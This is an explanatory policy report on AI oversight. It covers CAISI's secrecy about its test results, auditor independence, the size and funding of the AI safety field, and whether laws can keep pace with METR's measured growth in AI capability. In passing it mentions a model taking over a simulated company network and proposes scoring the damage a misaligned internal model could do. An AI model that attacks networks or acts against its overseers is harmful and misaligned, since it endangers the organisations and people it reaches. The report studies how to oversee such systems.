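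Testing bodies have security reasons for keeping results secret. From a detailed report, a criminal could learn which model is best at hacking into banks and which of its safeguards is weakest, and a foreign government could learn how far American developers have got. CAISI also tests models before they are released, and developers might share less with it if they expected it to publish their secrets.

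Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June to ask them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he accepted that hostile states may try to steal or sabotage AI systems and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests. CAISI's public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had also warned American businesses about security flaws in its models.

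Most of the security argument concerns details that a report can leave out. The Kimi K3 assessment gives success rates, methods and limits, but no attack code. Security researchers often tell a company about a flaw privately and publish it after the company has had time to fix it. CAISI could do the same. Mahmood suggests a quarterly report to senior officials with a classified annex, and the same format would suit a public version.

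A general need for secrecy doesn't easily explain why CAISI treats Kimi K3 and American models differently. If publishing how well a model can hack is too dangerous, it should be more dangerous for Kimi K3, which anyone can run without safeguards, than for an American model that its developer can monitor and withdraw. Commercial confidentiality may explain part of the difference. CAISI may also be reluctant to publicise American companies' faults because its mandate includes guarding them against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974 and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

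The Associated Press also reported in November that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics fear advisers could soften findings to please the industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI. Others think closer ties to the President could bring CAISI more influence and money.

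Being close to political leaders does not by itself make a testing body unreliable. UK AISI describes itself as a research organisation "in the heart of the UK government", and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, yet it continues to publish. The American arrangement is more worrying because it is informal. No public rule sets who may see a finding first, who may change it, or whether CAISI may publish it over an adviser's objection. If CAISI cleared a model, outsiders would have no good way to tell whether the testers or the White House had made that decision.

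### Has anyone acted on the findings?

Developers have at least sometimes acted on public testers' findings, as with the repairs to ChatGPT Agent. Transformer found that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported faults that the companies did not mention, but it would probably find fewer because it has about a sixth of UK AISI's budget.

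The evidence that CAISI's findings have changed government decisions is much weaker. Its test of Fable 5 seems to have had little influence on the decision to block the model, although Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities. According to Transformer, CAISI also had only a minor role in the decisions about GPT-5.6. No one in the federal government is legally required to consider its findings.

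Officials have also disagreed about what CAISI is for. MeriTalk reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, once wanted it to focus on standards, "what NIST is really good at". By July he was telling Congress that it needed more resources to recruit people who could test models.

UK AISI has no more legal power than CAISI, but Transformer argues that it has more influence because it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of British regulators. This suggests CAISI could gain influence without a new law if other agencies used its results. CAISI already has an agreement to help test AI systems that federal agencies might buy. Developers that could otherwise ignore a CAISI report may take it more seriously if a government contract depends on it.

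Congress could require any official who blocks or clears a model to publish a summary of CAISI's finding and explain any disagreement with it. The official would still decide, but would find it harder to ignore the testers.

### Could private auditors do the job?

The White House accord already calls for its signatories to hire private auditors. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have moved CAISI out of NIST and had it license such auditors. Developers would have needed a licensed auditor but, Transformer notes, could have ignored the auditor's recommendations.

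An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to stop auditors from favouring the companies that pay them. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this arrangement, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for one common pollutant, when the true figure was 59%.

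The researchers and the state regulator changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. The auditors became 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. So private auditors can be fairly honest about the companies they inspect if those companies neither choose them nor set their pay. Because the experiment changed several rules at once, it can't show how much changing only the payment would have achieved.

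The same system would be harder to run for AI. An engineer can measure a chimney again to check whether the auditor told the truth. If two teams test a model and only one gets it to complete an attack, the other may have been careless, short of computing power or unlucky. AI also has only a handful of leading developers, compared with hundreds of factories in Gujarat, so an auditor that angered one of them could not easily avoid working with it again.

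Evaluators can also depend on developers for access. METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, relies on donations, but it still needs developers to let it see their models and records. A developer that disliked its conclusions could refuse next time. A law would therefore have to guarantee evaluators access as well as payment.

Public testing would be relatively easy to fund. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through mandatory, non-negotiable fees on the companies it oversees. If the six companies that signed the White House accord equally split the cost of a testing programme of $84 million a year, each would pay $14 million a year, compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train one leading model.

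Under such a system, auditors could do much of the routine work, including checking whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not the tests that need classified knowledge. The government would also have to repeat some of the auditors' tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and judge whether different results were due to dishonesty or to the difficulty of the measurement. CAISI would need people at least as skilled as the auditors to do this, and it has 20 to 30 employees for all its work.

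## How small is the expert community, and does it matter?

CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office recruit from a small profession. Somewhere between one thousand and several thousand people worldwide work full time on the risks of advanced AI. People who train newcomers argue that the field's small size gives each newcomer unusual influence. Critics worry that the small size leaves governments dependent on AI companies or on a few like-minded donors.

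### The counts

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed count. McAleese listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, and then made "an intuitive guess" at how many full-time equivalents each devotes to AI safety (two people working half-time make one). The total in September 2025 was about 1,100. About 600 worked on technical safety, meaning research into how to make AI systems reliable and keep them under control, and about 500 worked on policy, campaigning and similar tasks.

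The guesses are probably too low for the big companies. The list includes 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, but one reader of the analysis thought there were more than 40. It includes no policy staff at Anthropic, and it leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety. But it does include 55 people at the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which do a lot of work on AI's present effects on society.

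80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, has published two estimates of how many people do so. In January 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* put the number at 400, with about 800 more in complementary roles. In February 2026, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) raised the estimate to "a few thousand", because McAleese's count may miss organisations that don't call their work AI safety. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that thousands rather than tens of thousands work on misalignment. He also mentions newer estimates that 80,000 Hours commissioned but has not published.

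| Estimate | Who it covers | Basis | Number | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, January 2023 | People working directly to prevent an AI catastrophe | Estimate with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000 | 400 | Wide range, now out of date |
| McAleese, September 2025 | Staff of listed safety organisations | Public information and guesswork | 1,100 | Probably too low |
| Qureshi, February 2026 | People focused on the most serious AI risks | Judgement | A few thousand | Could be off by a factor of two or more |

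One training organisation's results suggest the higher figure is closer to the truth. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, BlueDot Impact has taught more than 7,000 people about AI safety, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. If only 1,100 people worked in it, BlueDot's former students would hold almost every job. BlueDot may define the field more loosely than McAleese does, but the field has probably also grown well beyond 1,100 people.

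### Who else could count

Counting everyone at the three public testing bodies raises the total a little. McAleese's list has 135 people there, while the latest staff figures add up to about 250, though many of those at the EU AI Office are not safety specialists. There is no good count of the other civil servants who deal with AI, such as the FDA staff who review medical devices and the Commerce Department staff who license chip exports.

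Companies employ far more people to work on AI governance in a broader sense. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, found that 77% of the organisations surveyed were working on it. Most of this work is compliance, such as checking that a bank's lending software obeys the law. A compliance officer who does this very well may not know how to test whether a model can help design a virus.

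Estimates of the community's size depend most on whether they include academics. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis from a research group at Georgetown University, counts about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. It defines safety very broadly, so it probably includes much work on AI ethics and computer security. If each article had three authors and the average author wrote three of the articles, about 45,000 people contributed. Those author figures are only illustrative, but they show how including academics can turn a field of a thousand into one of tens of thousands. Even so, the articles made up about 2% of all AI research.

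The narrow counts also miss people in China. McAleese lists about 45 at Chinese organisations, or 4% of the total. But ETO's *AI safety* page shows 6,772 English-language articles with Chinese authors from 2019 to 2024 and 11,829 with American authors, and the Chinese number grew more than five times as fast. A list compiled from English-language websites and personal contacts tends to include people already in the same network.

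### Where they work and who pays them

By McAleese's figures, about 15% of technical safety researchers work at four large developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta), 22% at universities and 8% in government. The rest are at non-profits and smaller companies, including METR and Apollo Research, which test models. The largest of the non-technical organisations are the EU AI Office, with 50 people, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in London and Washington, with 40.

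The field is growing quickly, but AI companies are growing faster, in both staff and money, according to 80,000 Hours. McAleese's estimate of the number of people in technical safety doubled from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or about 26% a year. A reader of the analysis estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year. If the two groups grew by 26% and 35% a year, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would fall by nearly 30% in five years. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

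Much of the money for AI safety comes from one donor, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It gave about $400 million in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The next largest donor, Longview Philanthropy, may increase its giving from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. These figures are often guesses and may count some money twice. If they are roughly right, Coefficient's share of the three donors' giving will fall from 87% to about 63%, but it will still give more than 60 times CAISI's budget.

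Nearly all of Coefficient's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the technology news site TNW. A single grant can be very large for the organisation that receives it. The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. A year earlier, McAleese had counted only 25 people at Epoch.

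### From a course to a government office

A typical recruit starts with a free or cheap course, like BlueDot's, and then applies for a fellowship that pays a stipend and provides a mentor for a few months. MATS, a leading research fellowship, reports that about 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. After a fellowship, someone interested in government might join a think tank such as RAND or a congressional office, and later move to a committee or an agency. Most federal jobs require American citizenship, and some require a security clearance that can take many months.

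Training programmes in this field produce many more researchers than officials. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others will complete programmes in 2026. Some of the 300 will organise events or write for newspapers instead of working in government. Published placement figures, such as BlueDot's, usually combine all employers, so they don't show how many people went to work in government.

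Some newer programmes are for people in mid-career. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy.

Pay explains some of the shortage in government, but less for policy staff than for researchers.

| Job | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Research scholar at GovAI, Washington, 2026 | $100,000–165,000 |
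| Most US civil servants, upper limit | Just under $200,000 |
| Legal and compliance staff in technology companies, median | $205,000 |
| Technical AI governance staff in technology companies, median | $221,000 |
| The most sought-after AI researchers | Millions |

The GovAI salary is from the *Opportunities Board* of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how people can do the most good and took an early interest in AI risk. The two medians are from IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*. Most of the report's respondents hold an IAPP certificate, so they may not be typical.

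The researchers CAISI needs most, those who can find the flaws in a frontier model, might give up most of their income to work there, while a lawyer who leaves a technology company for a senior federal job might lose little or no salary. UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but far below what the top companies pay.

### Does one more person make an unusual difference?

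Qureshi argues that because AI risk is so neglected, each additional person can make a bigger difference. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* adds that politicians rely on experts for most technical subjects, so even fairly junior staff can have a lot of influence.

American controls on AI chips are the best example of a small group of experts influencing policy. In 2019 Jason Matheny, a former intelligence research official, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Saif Khan, a researcher there, traced how chips are made and found that China depended on equipment from a few companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. He recommended that the three countries jointly restrict its export. In 2021 Matheny, Khan and Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, took technology posts in the Biden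 White House. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

The Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Dutch government to withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines from China, so the idea did not originate with CSET. But a few people who understood the supply chain helped turn a general wish to slow China into rules on specific chips and machines.

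They also had advantages that most experts lack. Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, so the government already had the power it needed. Both parties wanted to be tough on China. It's also easy to choose this case in hindsight, because few people remember the many careful reports that officials ignored.

The value of one more person also depends on who would otherwise have done the job. IAPS, a think tank that runs a policy fellowship, once received thousands of applications for a single round. Someone who gets into a programme like that usually takes the place of someone nearly as good. But when IAPS tried to hire someone to help run the fellowship, only a few qualified people applied, so a good candidate for that job could make a real difference.

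80,000 Hours applies similar reasoning to BlueDot. If BlueDot's courses made each of the 1,000 people now working in the field 10% more likely to join, that would be equivalent to creating 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, but the method is sensible because it credits BlueDot only for the change its courses made, not for everyone who took one.

A person in the right post at the right time can have great influence, but the average newcomer probably doesn't. 80,000 Hours recruits people for this work, and stories like the chip controls make the career look like a more reliable route to influence than it is.

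### Does scarcity make governments depend on companies?

A government that can't hire its own experts has to rely on outside ones. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked at the companies that build them, so hiring them raises questions about their loyalty, as with Collin Burns's quick removal from CAISI. Distrusting everyone with company experience leaves officials with even fewer candidates, but if they ignore the question of loyalty, a regulator may go easy on a former or future employer.

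Expertise solves only part of the problem, though. UK AISI relies much less on companies' own judgement than CAISI does, but it still needs their permission to test an unreleased model. Even if it hired another hundred people, Britain would need a law giving its testers access.

History also suggests that a few experts with legal power can be quite independent. Frances Kelsey knew far less about thalidomide than the company did, but the company had to satisfy her. A small staff with that authority may be in a stronger position than a large one that relies on companies' voluntary cooperation.

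A newer form of dependence is financial. According to TNW, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. If these donors gave away 10% a year, they would spend about $37 billion across all causes. Even a small part of that would transform AI safety. But much of this wealth is in AI company shares, so, as TNW argued, the budgets of critics who relied on it would rise and fall with the value of the companies they scrutinize.

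Donors can influence experts without threatening them. The head of a think tank who hopes for a grant from Anthropic employees might delay a report that criticises Anthropic. Public money and donors with no stake in AI would reduce this risk, but governments currently spend much less on this work than private donors do.

### Does a small network narrow the options?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, mainly through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some were working on AI legislation. Critics feared that the fellows would shift Congress's attention from present harms such as discrimination to speculative future dangers, and that this might benefit AI companies. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to the industry, including its $30 million grant to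 OpenAI in 2017 and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, did not select people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, and included fellows with a range of views. Outside funding for congressional fellows was also not new, as the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. Congress became more dependent on outside help when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

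The reply is reasonable, but a programme can favour one outlook without testing applicants for it. If a donor interested in catastrophic risk pays for a fellowship, and people hear about it through groups that share that interest, the applicants will tend to share it too. That doesn't show that the fellows gave bad advice. Some of the proposals critics linked to this network, such as testing and reporting, would restrict AI companies. A ban on outside money for fellows would leave most offices with less technical knowledge, while company lobbyists could still offer theirs. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others were helping to fund another group of AI fellows in the Senate. Congress would do better to pay for technical staff itself, or at least to publish who funds each fellow and keep fellows away from bills that affect their funders.

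The research field has become more concentrated in other ways. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces how research directions developed, finds that work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety rose to about 60%, and most of that work centred on a handful of organisations, of which Anthropic was the best connected. Some of this shift was a natural response to having powerful models to study. But a field that mostly studies how to make models safer may give less thought to whether companies should build them at all.

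*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that Anthropic employees' donations will make this worse. The donors may disagree about many things, but they share an employer, social circles, advisers and an interest in Anthropic's success. According to the essay, these ties will lead them to agree enough to shape what gets funded. It acknowledges that some employees may support Anthropic's critics, and that government money for AI safety is growing. The prediction is plausible, and the essay presents it as testable once the donations arrive.

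The public debate is much wider than the funding. McQue's (2026) guide for NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes competing factions that include figures as different as the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the populist commentator Steve Bannon. In 2026 members of Congress considered proposals ranging from a ban on superintelligence to an override of state AI laws, and no donor or network kept either idea from being heard.

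A narrow set of funders probably has more effect on which ideas people develop in detail. Politicians can call for almost anything, but developing a proposal takes months of writing definitions, answering objections and estimating costs. The Center for AI Policy, a small group in Washington, published a draft licensing law in 2024 and ran short of money in 2025 after most of the field's institutional donors turned it down. The donors may simply have thought the group was ineffective. But if they are wrong, a group that depends on so few donors has almost no other source of money.

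### Would more experts change what governments do?

California's SB 1047 had plenty of expert support. State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored the bill, the Center for AI Safety's political arm helped develop it, and the legislature amended it for months. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's best-known AI researchers, supported it. Both houses passed it by large majorities, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

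Another hundred policy researchers probably wouldn't have changed Newsom's mind about the bill. Prominent experts already disagreed about it, and a larger field might just have supplied more experts to each side. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued publicly that the bill would harm universities and open-source developers, and Newsom later chose her as one of the leaders of the group that wrote the California report.

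The chip controls involved fewer experts but had a better result, because the President wanted to act and already had the legal power. In these two cases, authority and political will mattered more than the number of experts. Two cases can't prove a rule, especially since governments find it much easier to restrict a rival country than a powerful local industry. But they give some reason to doubt that a bigger field would produce better policy by itself.

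Failed proposals can still be useful. 80,000 Hours thinks SB 1047 probably introduced many policymakers to the main questions in AI governance. When legislators wrote SB 53 a year later, they had a text to build on and knew where the objections would come from.

Experts matter more once politicians have decided to act. 80,000 Hours gives the example of opioids. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 with broad public support, but they dealt mainly with prescriptions even as illegally made fentanyl was becoming the bigger killer, and deaths kept rising through 2022. AI changes faster than the drug trade, so an AI law would need experts who could notice such a shift and adjust the rules.

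Most American AI policy is voluntary for now, which hides the shortage of experts. The shortage would become obvious if Congress passed a law like SAFE that placed government evaluators inside AI companies. Ten evaluators at each of five leading developers would make 50, about twice CAISI's staff. An agency the size of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with close to 3,000 employees, would need more people than McAleese counted in the entire field. Many of them could be lawyers, inspectors and security specialists from other industries, but experts would still have to teach them how frontier models work, and AI companies are trying to hire those same experts.

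## Can institutions keep pace with AI development?

Even a government with all the experts it wanted would need rules for them to apply, and writing those rules can take years. The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues popularised the term in a 2011 book, and the idea is closely related to Collingridge's dilemma. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) depicts the problem as a graph in which AI capability rises exponentially while oversight rises in a straight line. The straight line is a little too simple, because governments often do nothing for years and then a great deal at once. But the graph suggests measuring the problem by how much AI changes in the time it takes to write a rule.

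### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring software, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and legislators had to write those rules while still negotiating the rest.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
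| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring |
| August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Hiring software will therefore come under the Act's main duties more than six and a half years after the proposal.

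The postponement did not affect the main duties for frontier models, and it shows that the EU can legislate faster. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. Eight months is quick for an EU law, though legislators probably find it easier to agree to give companies more time than to impose new duties.

In the United States, most of the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. The delay would give the regulator time to hire people and write standards, but by then the models it had to regulate would be different from the ones Congress had in mind.

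### How much AI changes in that time

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. It pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success at a task based on how long the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's "time horizon" as the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

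In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year.

| Government process | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
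|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a new model under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | 0.27 | 1.2 times |
| Super Intelligence Force's first decisions | 120 days | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| EU postponement for high-risk uses | 16 months | 4.4 | 22 times |
| Wait before most of SAFE applies | 18 months | 5 | 32 times |

A 30-day review takes about a quarter of the doubling time, so its findings should still be fairly current when it ends. Over SAFE's 18 months, a 27-hour time horizon would grow to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work.

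Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, and it was slower in the past. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Even at that rate, they doubled about six times between the EU's proposal of the AI Act and its entry into force.

The trend could also speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a separate METR study that estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI doing some of the research. However, growth in computing power and research staff may slow.

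### Why task length is not a measure of risk

A model that can do tasks 32 times longer is not 32 times more dangerous. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model that correctly answers a ten-minute question about a pathogen might be more dangerous than one that can build a payroll system, which might take a person three weeks. The danger also depends on who can use the model, how good its safeguards are and how well potential victims have prepared, none of which a time horizon measures.

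The same proportional increase in task length can make tasks slightly harder for AI or much harder. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

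The horizons are imprecise. METR treats the human time for each task as known exactly, even when few people tried it or none succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, which matters more for comparing AI with legislation, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, the check could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might bias the doubling time.

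A more serious objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam got the projections by converting scores on a general capability index into task lengths, so the ratios are rough. But other evidence also shows a gap. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not find a single one useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). None of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real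 work?*

But AI is also improving quickly at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks given to them in October, up from 23% in March. Unreliability also hinders attackers less than employers. An employer may have no use for a model that fails nine times in ten, but an attacker may need only one success. Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

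METR's doubling time is best used as a rough guide to how soon officials will need to review a test result or legal definition. They have to judge the danger by other means.

### How far forecasters were wrong

Slow legislation would matter less if governments could predict AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18.

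Some of the forecasts were far too low. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July.

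Todd scored forecasters rather than ministries, but a ministry that had relied on superforecasters would have prepared for much slower AI progress than occurred. It would have done better relying on company leaders, even though they have an obvious interest in making AI sound powerful.

These results cover a single period, in which almost everyone faced the same surprise, so they are weak evidence that forecasts will be too low next time. Some forecasts were too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*, and they later revised this to about 75%.

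Cotra's forecasts are a warning against overcorrecting. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest AI time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, she thought that guess was much too conservative. Her first guess now looks fairly accurate, since METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, though METR used different tasks, so the comparison is loose.

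*Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026), an OECD paper, could not rule out any of its scenarios for AI progress, which range from a plateau to acceleration. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* therefore recommends arrangements that would work whether progress slowed, continued or accelerated, with reviews every three or six months. At the rate METR currently measures, the length of tasks AI can complete would more than triple between six-month reviews, so three-month reviews seem better for frontier models.

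### Triggers, and how they go out of date

Governments could act faster by using conditional rules, which Winter and Bullock favour. Under such a rule, a duty begins automatically when something measurable happens. The best-known trigger is the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 computing operations. Amin and colleagues would go further and have a failed safety test automatically halt a release, so that nobody under commercial pressure could overrule it.

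A trigger based on computing power becomes less reliable over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a paper by researchers working with Epoch AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 operations because models trained with that much are dangerous, and the computation needed to train an equally capable model keeps halving every eight months. After eight months, a developer could build such a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and the rule would not cover it. After two years, 1.25 × 10^25 would be enough. After about 27 months, the figure would fall to 10^25, the EU's lower threshold, and any further improvement would put such a model below that threshold too.

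Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, or let it use more computing power when answering. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* notes that much recent progress in mathematics, programming and science came from these methods, and concludes that rules based only on the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

A fixed threshold can also cover too much. As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, models that are no longer near the frontier will cross it, and a small agency will spend its time on their paperwork. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid this, but, like SAFE's limits on capabilities, it might discourage developers from looking for those abilities.

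### Delegated powers and expiry dates

A legislature can let an agency update rules without passing a new law. For example, the European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, although the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. Three months is most of the doubling time METR estimates for the length of tasks AI can complete, but it is much shorter than the more than three years the Act itself took to pass.

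In 1984 the US Congress created a faster procedure for banning drugs because chemists were altering illegal drugs more quickly than officials could ban each new version. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can now ban a substance on 30 days' notice for up to two years, with a possible one-year extension, while it studies the evidence. In February 2018 it used this power to ban the chemical relatives of fentanyl as a class, so that a small change to the molecule no longer produced a legal drug.

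This approach would be hard to copy for AI. The DEA could define the class by its chemical structure, but dangerous models share no structure that a legal definition could use. American agencies have also had less freedom to interpret ambiguous statutes since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of them. Congress would therefore have to spell out an AI regulator's powers clearly, which would require some of the foresight that delegation was meant to make unnecessary.

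An expiry date makes it less risky to pass a rule early, because a bad rule should lapse without a vote. But legislators often renew such rules. Congress extended the temporary ban on fentanyl-related substances several times and made it permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after the DEA first imposed it.

Legal powers can also expire despite broad support. In July 2023 the US government lost its power to inspect high-risk chemical plants for protection against terrorism. The House had voted almost unanimously to renew the power, but one senator blocked a quick vote and it lapsed. An AI law could reduce this danger by making the regulator's power to inspect permanent and putting expiry dates only on provisions that become outdated, such as thresholds.

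### Early warning on the model of bank supervision

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound, and few noticed that many banks were making the same bad bet. Reforms after the crisis added protections for the whole financial system, such as a capital buffer that banks have to build up when lending is growing unusually fast.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for models that AI companies use internally, which most laws barely cover. Mehta argues that discovering a risk doesn't mean anyone will act on it. Under the proposal, company staff, outside researchers and government testers would report dangerous findings to a central office. The office would pass each report to specialists in the relevant area, such as biology or model theft, who would already have a response plan.

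The second part of the proposal would tighten controls automatically as risk grew. One of its three measures estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

risk score = training computation × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely connected system in the industry so far. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, with autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.1, has a score of 2 × 10^26 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10^25. If the company then connects it to most of its internal software and reach rises to 0.5, the score becomes 5 × 10^25, although the model has not changed. The company might then have to isolate the model from some networks, slow its deployment or pay for another audit.

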